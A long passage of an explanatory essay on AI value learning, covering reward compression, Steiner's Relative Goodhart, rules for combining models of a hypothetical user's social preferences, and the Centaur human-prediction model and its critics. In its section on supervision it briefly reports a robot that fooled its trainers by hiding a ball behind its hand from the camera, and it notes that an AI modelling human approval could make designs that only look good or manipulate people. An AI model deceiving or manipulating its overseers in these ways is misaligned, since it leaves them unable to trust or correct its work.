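Wentworth replied that this was ordinary uncertainty about a latent variable, as with temperature. He said that if two people had similar rewards and still disagreed, they must have started with different assumptions, somehow built into their bodies. But measuring more particles reduces our uncertainty about the temperature, whereas watching the singer for longer doesn't reduce our uncertainty about him. The singer's case is more like that of Alice at the poker table, with rewards in place of behaviour. Wentworth's answer does give supporters of the brain-state view something to look for, since a person's starting assumptions would be physical facts about her.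 An investigator could use them to predict which account she would accept, but would still have to decide whether accepting it made it true.

### Disowning an urge

Byrnes disagreed most strongly about drugs. He pointed out that some people say a drug is awesome and that they want it, while others say it has hijacked their reward system. In his view, the difference lies in how they feel about themselves taking it. A person can find the drug attractive but hate the thought of being someone who takes it, perhaps because of what others would think. She then describes the urge as something that happens to her from outside. Byrnes thinks this description comes from what she finds motivating, and not simply from weighing the evidence and finding a faulty signal.

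He gave the example of someone whose allergy pill makes her more and more tired. At first she may blame the pill. Eventually she may stop caring about work and her New Year's resolutions and say she just wants to go to bed. The pill is still affecting her, but she has started to treat the tiredness as her own wish.

The reply was that this fits the original model. If taking a drug and being someone who takes it bring different rewards, a person will estimate a different value for each, which explains how they can be drawn to the drug and ashamed of it. But Byrnes had asked why such a person dismisses the attraction as interference while accepting the shame as evidence. The shame comes from the reward system too, so the model must include some reason for the person to trust it more.

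Long addiction is also a problem for the compression test. A single rush looks like a glitch in the reward signal, but years of heroin can change a person's rewards as lastingly as pregnancy does, and two sets of values might then summarise those rewards better than one. Wentworth accepted something like this in the discussion of his *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), saying that heroin already lets people overwrite their values. He added that people typically want to avoid this by the standard of their current values but have no particular reason to undo it once it has happened, a claim many recovering addicts would dispute.

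*Human Values ≠ Goodness* tells readers to find their values by noticing what feels "yummy" when they imagine it, and contrasts these values with "Goodness", meaning whatever people tell each other to value. One critic compared a heroin addict with a gay man in a society that condemns both. Each feels a strong pull towards something and is ashamed of it, so the essay treats them alike. The critic thought a good account of values should distinguish them, because the addict was right that he didn't want to have his desire, while the gay man was mistaken in thinking the same about his. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that a drug is a known way of interfering with rewards, but that explanation works less well for an addiction that has lasted for years than for the first few doses.

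### Acting against one's rewards

People sometimes choose things that bring them little reward. One reader of the 2024 essay mentioned hunger strikes, and a critic of the 2025 one described buying groceries for a sick friend. He considered helping sick friends one of his values, but found the thought of the trip mostly annoying. The model can explain both cases, because in it people act on their estimates of what matters, not on the next reward. A hunger striker may have learned from a lifetime of rewards that she cares more about justice than about food.

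Wentworth first assumed that these estimates drive decisions directly. He dropped this assumption after considering people who knowingly act against their values. His revised view fits these cases better but makes the theory harder to test, because neither a person's next reward nor her next choice has to match her values.

Another reader imagined losing all her reward signals and receiving a device that let her program new ones. She thought she would use her remaining sense of what mattered to restore the old signals, which suggested that her values didn't depend on the signals alone. Wentworth compared her to an engineer who rebuilds a messaging app's lost database from temporary copies, even though the database is the authoritative record of the messages. He thought a mind that had never had rewards or values would have no reason to program any particular ones. The comparison works if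 everything she remembers valuing came from earlier rewards, but less well if she also reached some of her values by argument, because those values would have no original reward signals to restore.

### Do rewards compress?

Wentworth and Lorell admit that their view depends on the empirical claim that some consistent valuation makes a person's reward signals much easier to summarise. If none does, the sceptic is right that the person has no values. In January 2025, Wentworth gave three reasons to think the model is roughly correct. Rewards seem to train people's values, yet most people avoid heroin, and people can come to value things their ancestors never encountered, such as sports cars. He knew of only one kind of model that explains all three. He said the model should be testable in principle, but these observations do not measure how well anyone's reward signals can be summarised.

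To run such a test, researchers would need a long record of one person's reward signals and of what was happening at the time. They would first have to choose which signals to record, a choice that could affect the result because "wanting" and "liking" differ. They would also need to compare a summary in terms of values with other kinds of summary. For example, a short description of the hypothalamus and the state of the body might predict a rat's rewards from salt better than any list of what the rat cares about. The rewards would then compress very well, but the summary would describe the rat's physiology rather than its values.

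## Two models of one person and what an AI should do

Even if Ines's rewards compress well, two summaries of them might be equally short and fit equally well. An AI that had both would still have to act, and its choice between them would hardly matter in familiar situations but could matter a great deal in unfamiliar ones.

Suppose that an assistant program arranges Ines's social life, and that she has so far spent between 0 and 10 hours a week in company. The assistant has two models of how much she values x hours:

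first model: V(x) = x

second model: V(x) = x − x²/100.

Within the tested range, the models never differ by more than 10 per cent, and Ines's behaviour varies too much from week to week to favour either. At 100 hours, which would fill nearly all her waking time, the first model gives 100 and the second gives 0. If the assistant can arrange as much company as it likes, the result depends on how it combines the two:

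| Rule | Hours chosen | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the average | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Maximise the sum of the logarithms | 67 | 67 | 22 |
| Maximise the worse of the two | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Stop when they differ by 10 per cent | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The average of the two models is x − x²/200, which is highest at 100 hours. Armstrong mentioned the sum of logarithms on the AXRP podcast as an example of a conservative compromise. Maximising the lower of the two values, which sounds even more cautious, amounts to maximising the second model, because that model always gives the lower value, and Ines then gets five times as much company as she has ever had.

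Only the last rule keeps her within the tested range, but it chooses 10 hours even though both models give 50 a higher value. The assistant has a reason to stop at 10 only if other models might fit just as well, and one is easy to find. For example, x − x³/1000 also stays within 10 per cent of the first model up to 10 hours, but it gives −75 at 50 hours and −900 at 100. If the assistant adds this model, maximising the average gives 28 hours, maximising the lowest of the three values gives 18, and the last rule still gives 10.

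### With and without true values

Steiner's essay series *Reducing Goodhart*, which ends with *Goodhart: Endgame*, examines what exactly goes wrong if the assistant fills 100 hours. People usually apply Goodhart's law to value learning by supposing that Ines has true values and that the assistant's model is a stand-in for them. Steiner calls this Absolute Goodhart. It makes value learning look hopeless, because even if the model is very close to her true values, the assistant will miss them if it optimizes for the model hard enough.

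In Relative Goodhart, the picture he prefers, people have no true values for a model to get wrong, so we can only compare one set of inferred values with another. On this view, the assistant's two models of Ines at 100 hours are both acceptable descriptions of her, even though they no longer agree.

Steiner thinks the difference affects what an AI should do. If one model is right and the assistant doesn't know which, the standard advice is to give each a probability and maximise the expected value. With even odds, maximising the average leads to 100 hours. If no model is uniquely right, the assistant doesn't have to average, and people can ask it to give more weight to the pessimistic model because that is how they want to be treated. Steiner imagines ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine give a meal a score of 2 out of 10, and the tenth gives it 1,000 out of 10. The average is about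 102, but he wouldn't want an AI to serve the meal because of one model's extremely high score.

Someone who believes in true values can be careful too. She can allow for models that nobody has thought of yet, or have the assistant try 12 hours and see how Ines responds. So the two pictures may lead to similar behaviour when the assistant can go slowly.

A commenter on the series thought that Steiner had made the problem harder. The commenter argued that Goodhart's law describes the best case, in which correct values exist and we still fail to reach them, and that we are worse off if they don't exist. Steiner's answer is that true values would be unknown, whereas we can inspect the models. The assistant can calculate that its first two models differ by half at 50 hours without knowing which is right. This is an advantage, but only for the models on the assistant's list.

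Steiner accepts the usual picture for simple failures. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring, the dolphins may learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. We don't need a theory of values to see that the trainers wanted something else.

### Failures that need no true values

Steiner describes three kinds of bad behaviour that are possible even if nobody has true values. One is that an AI might model people in a way they would reject. A model in which people want whatever they do would fit all their behaviour, but it would imply that an addict wants every relapse. Most people have a meta-preference against being modelled this way, because they want others to recognise some of their actions as mistakes.

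An AI might also settle conflicts between models badly. Steiner is thinking of his day as a series of activities when he says he likes dancing, and of himself as having a series of brief sensations when he says he likes the taste of sugar. Both are reasonable ways to model him, but he would object if an AI kept him at home eating sugar and never let him dance. He would also object if an AI broke every tie between people's moral intuitions by choosing whichever option led to more paperclips, even if neither option was clearly wrong in any single case.

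Finally, an AI might push the world into a state where talk of preferences no longer works. An assistant that got Ines addicted to heroin would do this, because talk of what she wants works only in a limited range of environments, as with Steiner's thermostat. Steiner thinks that where the models all disagree, there is no hidden fact that such a world would be good for us, though some people hope that a wonderful world lies beyond anything we can now describe.

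### Supervision, limits and imitation

Steiner uses these failures to judge proposals for building safe AI. He looks for methods that respond to the full range of what people value, let people express their meta-preferences, avoid pushing the world far from familiar conditions, and don't do anything obviously bad. His verdicts on three proposals are roughly these:

| | Human supervision | Limits on large effects | Imitating human reasoning |
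|---|---|---|---|
| Full range of values | Yes, with enough effort | Not addressed | Yes |
| Meta-preferences | Unclear | Only a few settings | A limited but important set |
| Familiar conditions | Usually | Yes | As far as human judgement would |
| Nothing obviously bad | While people understand the AI | Not addressed | Better than people manage |

Supervision makes it harder for an AI to cheat than to be honest. The dolphins' trainers could inspect the whole pool before handing out any fish. But supervisors can judge only what they understand. Steiner cites an experiment in which people tried to train a robot to pick up a ball, and it fooled them by putting its hand between the ball and the camera. Tools that explain an AI's reasoning would help, but whoever builds them has to learn how people want things explained, which raises many of the same problems as value learning.

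Limits on large effects include penalties for side effects and for gaining power. Capping Ines's time with other people at 10 hours a week would be another such limit. It would stop the assistant from filling her week, but not from booking all 10 hours with people she can't stand. The cap could be combined with another method that handles her meta-preferences, but Steiner points out that these are hard to assign to a separate part of the system. Ines can have preferences about how the whole assistant works, including when the cap should apply.

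An AI that imitated human thinking, but was faster and somewhat better at it, would do fairly well on all four tests. Steiner's main worry, apart from how anyone would build it, is that the more designers improved its reasoning, the less its conclusions might reflect the values of the people it imitated. Designers would also need a standard for what counts as better reasoning, and he thinks that standard would have to come from people's meta-preferences.

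### Who chooses the starting point?

The appeal to meta-preferences looks circular. To find out how Ines wants to be modelled, the assistant has to interpret what she says and does, so it must already have some model of her. Steiner admits that his account refers to itself and thinks this is acceptable. In his view, people may want an AI to reason about them in a particular way without having a deep justification.

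Despite the circle, an AI could start with a rough model of Ines, ask her about it, revise it and ask again. But the result may depend on the starting point, because the AI may confirm whichever method it started with. An assistant that begins by trusting what Ines says might ask her whether her words or her actions should count for more, and hear that her words should. Another that begins by trusting what she does might notice that she judges her friends by their actions, and conclude that actions should count for more.

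Steiner thinks some dependence on the starting point is unavoidable, because designers must at least tell the AI to learn the values of people and not those of evolution. He is right, so the designers can't leave every decision about how to model Ines to her.

### When every option is new

Another reader of *Goodhart: Endgame* objected that sometimes every option lies outside the tested range, especially if we want AI to invent new technology. Suppose Ines has to move, and the only rooms she can find are in a house with 30 hours of company a week and one with 60. The rule that stops at 10 hours covers neither house. The assistant could choose the quieter house because its two original models disagree less about it, but both models rate the busier house higher.

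Armstrong thinks new situations constantly break the concepts that people's goals depend on. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him on AXRP, pressed him with the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a record of transactions that reaches a new length almost every day. Someone who wants a high bank balance might always want one, or might want one only until the blockchain reaches a certain length and then want a low one. Both accounts fit everything the person has done so far. Once the blockchain reaches that length, the two accounts imply opposite goals, and no compromise between them is possible.

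Armstrong replied that such a reversal should leave some trace in what the person says or does. If it doesn't, we should ignore it, as scientists ignore theories in which the laws of nature change on an arbitrary date. This is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about which changes matter, and Armstrong agreed that this judgement is human. The assistant's data don't show that hours of company matter to Ines but the length of the blockchain doesn't, so someone has to supply that distinction before "the tested range" means anything.

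People have also extended some values successfully. Armstrong's example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which the men who wrote those words did not intend. An AI that acted only where every eighteenth-century idea of equality agreed would not have made that extension. Keeping an AI within the tested range can therefore preserve the mistakes of the people who set the range.

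Armstrong's single utility function would give every situation a value. He and Steiner agree that we can choose a reasonable way to fill gaps in people's preferences, but they disagree about how much to fill. On Scott Alexander's diverging train lines, Steiner would stay close to the stops that the lines share, while Armstrong wants a route for the whole journey. Armstrong's approach has the advantage when staying near those stops isn't possible. But the value it gives to 100 hours of company would depend heavily on how he combined the models, as the table of rules shows.

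He isn't very worried about this, because people tend to get less from each extra unit of something they value. Nobody knows how many lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most people's answers would lead to a world with both art and living people. A compromise between such answers is probably safe, but a compromise between a love of company and a wish to be left alone might leave Ines with an amount of company that suits neither.

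### Many models or many desires

Steven Byrnes suggested that almost everything in Steiner's series would still make sense without the word "model". We could say instead that people have many preferences, which sometimes conflict, especially in unfamiliar situations. For example, someone who has to kill one person to save several wants to save lives but also doesn't want to kill. Byrnes thinks about motivation this way every day, and he found talk of conflicting models slightly odd.

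Steiner accepted the rewording but thought it could mislead. He had in mind something like ten thousand models, most of which overlap, whereas people who hear that someone has several competing desires imagine perhaps a couple of dozen parts bargaining. Byrnes answered that he had only meant to point out a parallel, and that they were working on different questions. He studies how the brain produces motivation, while Steiner studies how an AI would represent a person.

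The example of Ines shows why the parallel is incomplete. She may have a single liking for company that both of the assistant's models describe. She would feel no conflict at 10 hours and might feel none at 100. She can notice a conflict between two desires and try to resolve it, but only the assistant may be able to see a conflict between two models. It would have to tell her about the conflict before she could say how she wanted it resolved.

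### Predicting choices without naming wants

AI systems may already be able to model people the way people model each other. To do so, they would need concepts of the things people want, as Steiner's gym example showed. A tick's world, he notes in *The AI is the model*, contains little besides things to climb and warm-blooded animals, while Ines's contains gyms and friendships. Language models learn from vast amounts of text in which people use such concepts and explain one another's behaviour. In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues thought that language models might roughly capture the meaning of words such as "helpful" and "honest", but would be poor models of people on their own.

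A year later, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented Centaur, a language model trained specifically to predict people, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments in plain language, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. Then they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 further on this record, adjusting it only on the words that stood for a participant's response and giving it no labels for what any participant wanted.

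Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of its training. They measured error as the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each choice a participant made. The average error was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 64, 56 and 57 per cent. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well when the story changed, for example from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a game offered three options instead of two.

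Many of the models Centaur beat contain explicit values for each option, so Centaur is evidence that a system can predict choices well without a designer putting wants into it. Steiner suggested this in his exchange about predicting people who write about wanting. But the original Llama was trained on a great deal of text about what people want and may have developed its own representation of wants, so we can't conclude that Centaur works without one.

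Critics doubt that it has learned much about people. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between predicting someone's next choice and generating a whole series of choices. Suppose a player uses the left-hand slot machine for 50 turns because it pays better, then switches to the other machine for 50 turns because the odds have reversed. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets 98 of the 99 turns after the first right, but if it plays the game itself, it never switches.

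Namazova and colleagues found a milder version of this in Centaur. In a game with such a reversal, Centaur predicted a simulated learner better than the original Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted less clearly, and in some runs not at all. In another game, people explore more when they have more turns left, and Centaur failed to reproduce the pattern. Binz and colleagues had reported more encouraging results for the same game, with average scores of 54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people, but similar scores can come from different ways of playing. For an assistant considering 100 hours of company, the series of choices a model generates by itself matters more, because there is no record of Ines's earlier choices in that situation to copy.

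In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), researchers at Zhejiang University tested whether Centaur's predictions depend on a description of the task. They removed the instructions from the four tasks on which it had done best, and it still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models. It also did so when they instructed it to always answer "J". When they removed everything except the choices, it still outperformed those models on two tasks. It did worse in all these conditions than with the full text, so it makes some use of the context. But much of its success apparently comes from patterns in the sequence of answers. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that Centaur's creators did not respond to its questions about the study before publication.

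Centaur can also behave in ways no person could. Bowers (2025) reported that it sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly and could respond accurately within a thousandth of a second when asked to. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) add in *Not Even Wrong* that a system like this could equally well learn patterns that never occur in people, such as better memory for longer lists than for shorter ones. They call it a model of behaviour "sans cognition". If the model doesn't include people's limits, we can't use it to distinguish what Ines chose from what she would have chosen with a better memory.

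In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make an argument similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Many different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a good match with people's choices isn't evidence of a humanlike mechanism. They gave other language models information about the structure of one task, without training them on it, and some predicted people about as well as Centaur did. The same difficulty would arise if someone used a perfect predictor to serve Ines. It could forecast that she would accept an eleventh invitation, but someone would still have to decide whether she was getting what she wanted or failing to say no.

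### Inferring values from other values

People seem able to judge what others would want in situations that nobody has tested. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin probably values, such as health. He proposes that AI should also infer values from other values, as well as from behaviour.

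His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. In general, he writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. The impact of o on another outcome x is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus the expected value if it doesn't. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks vaccination would cut her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. The impact of vaccination is then −4 − (−10), or 6. If she values the sore arm it would give her at −1, being vaccinated is worth 5 to her. If she were already immune, the impact would be zero and the vaccination would be worth −1.

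This could help with Ines's social life. The assistant has never seen her spend 100 hours a week socializing, but it may know that she values her job, her training and time to read. It can work out that so much socializing would leave too little time for these, which counts against the first model. Her tested range is therefore wider than her record of socializing suggests.

The method could also work for some new technologies. A utility function can record that Miriam values vaccination and that she values being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. If someone invented a spray that prevented flu more reliably, an AI that knew her reason could infer that she would want the spray instead. De Font-Reaulx thinks even unprecedented catastrophes are easy cases, because they would destroy so much that people already value.

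But the inferences have to start from an assumption about what Miriam wants. An AI that wrongly assumed she wanted flu would conclude, just as logically, that she wanted to avoid the vaccine. If she then got vaccinated, it could explain this as a mistake. The formula also uses Miriam's own beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless.

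He treats values as psychological facts, and says that the value of an outcome is how the person would judge it if she encountered it. If so, 100 hours of company has a definite value for Ines, contrary to what Steiner thinks. But she could encounter it in more than one way. She might come to love a crowded house if her company increased by an hour a month, but hate it if the increase came all at once. The students whose prices followed their social security numbers give some reason to expect such differences. The definition would then give several values, and someone would have to choose among them.

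### Aiming at a good assistant

If people work out many of their preferences only when they need them, an AI can't always find an existing ranking. In the three-stage model of decisions that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose, a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs these against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Sometimes the weighing fails, and she neither prefers one option nor regards them as equally good. One way to represent this is to give an option a range of values instead of a single number. With the assistant's first two models, 10 hours of company would be worth between 9 and 10 to Ines, and 100 hours between 0 and 100. The assistant could treat the second range as a reason to ask her.

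They also suggest that an AI could identify people's mistakes more easily by assuming that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention, instead of looking for the simplest explanation of their behaviour. On this assumption, someone who forgot an appointment on a hectic day probably did want to keep it. They think this approach might avoid the problem with simplicity that Armstrong and Mindermann found. It probably would exclude the model in which Alice always does the opposite of what she wants, but it does so by making the normative assumption that people are reasonable.

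Their main proposal is that an AI should meet the standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, rather than try to satisfy a person's preferences across her whole life. The people it affects should help set these standards. A good social secretary would ask Ines before tripling her engagements, even if every available model predicted that she would be pleased. The assistant could follow this standard without settling how much she values company.

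The idea of a good assistant has also been tested only in a limited range of cases. Armstrong told AXRP that we know well-intentioned assistants from human examples, and that we would have to extend the concept to machines far more capable than any human. A human secretary can't redesign a client's neighbourhood to help the client meet more people, so nobody has had to decide whether a good secretary would. The familiar standards should be enough, though, for a program that only books evenings out.

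*Thoughts on Human Models* discusses whether AI systems should model people at all. Its example is an AI that designs a transport network for a new city. If the AI knows nothing about what people approve of, their approval of its design is decent evidence that the design is good. If it has an accurate model of their approval, it may produce a design that only looks good, and it could also manipulate them more easily. The essay calls for more research on AI that doesn't model people, but concedes that this is difficult, since even a transport network has to suit the people who use it.

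Ines's assistant has to model her, because its job is to know whom she would like to see. But it needn't be the only judge of how well it does that job. Its two models came from the same record of her weeks, so their agreement up to 10 hours is a weak check on either. A friend noticing that she looked worn out after nine hours of company would be a better check.
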